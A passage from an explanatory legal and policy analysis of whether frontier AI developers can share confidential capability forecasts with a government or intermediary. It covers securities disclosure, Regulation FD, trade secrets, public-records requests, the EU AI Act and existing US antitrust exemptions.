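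If companies share their forecasts only with a government, and officials do not pass one company's plans to another, rivals learn nothing from the scheme that could help them coordinate. This is therefore the safest version under competition law.

### Forecasts that matter to investors

Most of the likely contributors are now listed companies. SpaceX, which owns the former xAI, listed in June 2026. Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026, at an offering price that valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its offering to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

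Under US law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider its probability and its size. Suppose success with the next model would raise a $1.1 trillion company's value by 5%, or $55 billion. If investors think success is 40% likely and the company privately thinks it is 70% likely, the difference is worth $16.5 billion. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, and that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". An internal forecast of whether a training run will succeed could well be material.

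A company doesn't have to publish every material forecast, but its statements must not mislead. Suppose it tells investors that a capability "may" arrive soon while reporting a 5% chance to the intermediary. If the capability never arrives and the shares fall, investors could cite the 5% forecast as evidence that the statement was misleading. They would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them if the statement was in the prospectus for the shares they bought. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in such a document can still mislead if it omits important facts about its basis.

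A developer has reason not to tell investors that a capability is 90% likely and a regulator that it is 40% likely, since a court might one day see both numbers. But the developer can also avoid contradicting itself by being equally vague to everyone, and its lawyers would probably prefer that.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies that already report to investors from many private lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong. One way to qualify is to label a statement as a forecast and add meaningful warnings. The law excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic's offering did not have this protection and OpenAI's would not either. Courts can still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, but a company about to sell shares has good reason to write down few numbers. After listing, it can claim the statutory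 protection for new forecasts to investors.

Another US rule, Regulation FD, stops listed companies from giving material information selectively to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it. A government office or a non-profit intermediary would not usually be either. Rivals might count as such shareholders, because some of them own shares in each other. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, so a pool that passed Anthropic's forecast on to them could be giving material information to two of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

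A confidentiality agreement can remove much of this legal risk, because Regulation FD exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. Recipients would then generally have to avoid trading on it. The intermediary's staff and Anthropic's own forecasters would need similar restrictions, since some of those forecasters could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading. Engineers who have seen training results already face this problem, but a written forecast of 70% makes it easier to prove what they knew.

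### Keeping forecasts confidential

A forecast can be a trade secret if it is valuable because rivals don't know it and the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sharing it under a confidentiality agreement normally preserves this status. But the agreement can't undo a leak, and a rival accused of using a leaked forecast could claim it reached the same conclusion on its own. The intermediary could limit the damage from a leak by routinely collecting probabilities and asking for the technical reasons only when a probability is alarming.

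If the intermediary is a US federal agency, journalists and competitors can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential commercial information. In a 2019 case about grocery stores' sales data, the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers information a company keeps private and gives to the government with an assurance of privacy. The agency should give that assurance in writing before it receives any forecasts. The act does not apply to a private non-profit's own files, though it could apply to copies sent to an agency.

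Private intermediaries can still be subpoenaed. US law has no general privilege for business secrets, so a judge can order an intermediary to produce forecasts that are relevant to a case, though the judge will often limit who may read them. An organisation that held five rivals' forecasts would be an obvious target for a subpoena in a lawsuit like the one over the alleged slowdown. If developers calculated the average by secure multiparty computation, the intermediary would have no individual forecasts to hand over, but a court could still order each developer to produce its own.

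In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires confidentiality for trade secrets and other confidential business information. People can still request EU documents under a separate law. Officials can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies it. Requesters might well invoke that exception for a forecast that a model could soon help terrorists. Article 78 also mainly restricts who can see a forecast, rather than what the AI Office can do with it, so a forecast could still prompt an investigation.

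### Existing exemptions

US law already protects some exchanges between rivals:

| Model | What it offers | Why it does not fit a forecast pool | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exempts sharing of cyber-threat data from antitrust law and public-records requests | Does not permit exchanges of future competitive plans | Temporary; one extension ended on 30 September 2026 |
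| 2014 agency statement on cyber-threat data | Says that well-designed sharing is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns | Covers technical threats; does not bind courts | Officials still refer to it |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Limits damages for joint research that companies have notified to the government | Does not cover plans that the research does not require | In force |
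| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Gives companies an antitrust defence for agreements made under government supervision | Requires a national defence purpose | No expiry date |
| Aviation safety law | Lets the Federal Aviation Administration withhold voluntary safety reports | Covers aviation only | In force |

The 2015 cyber act comes closest to the protection a forecast pool would need. It also restricts regulators from using the shared data against the companies that supplied it, which would make a promise of non-enforcement more credible. But it explicitly does not permit exchanges of "information regarding future competitive planning", which could describe many capability forecasts. Congress let the act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it for short periods. It is unclear whether Congress renewed it after September 2026, and developers would hesitate to rely on protection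 that ends if Congress doesn't renew it in time.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the protection in the cooperative research act as only partial. It would be faster for the agencies to explain how they would treat a particular scheme. The law firm Pillsbury points to the joint statement on collaboration that the agencies issued during the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Neither an agency statement nor a letter would stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses.

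US officials seem open to giving guidance but wary of an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division in September, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the leading companies from competition. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that 11 states and the District of Columbia also oppose exceptions for particular industries.

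Developers have asked for far more than a forecast pool would require. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked only for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. If developers asked only to send test forecasts to a government, without release dates and with nothing passed back to rivals, the request would be much easier to approve and might not need an exemption.
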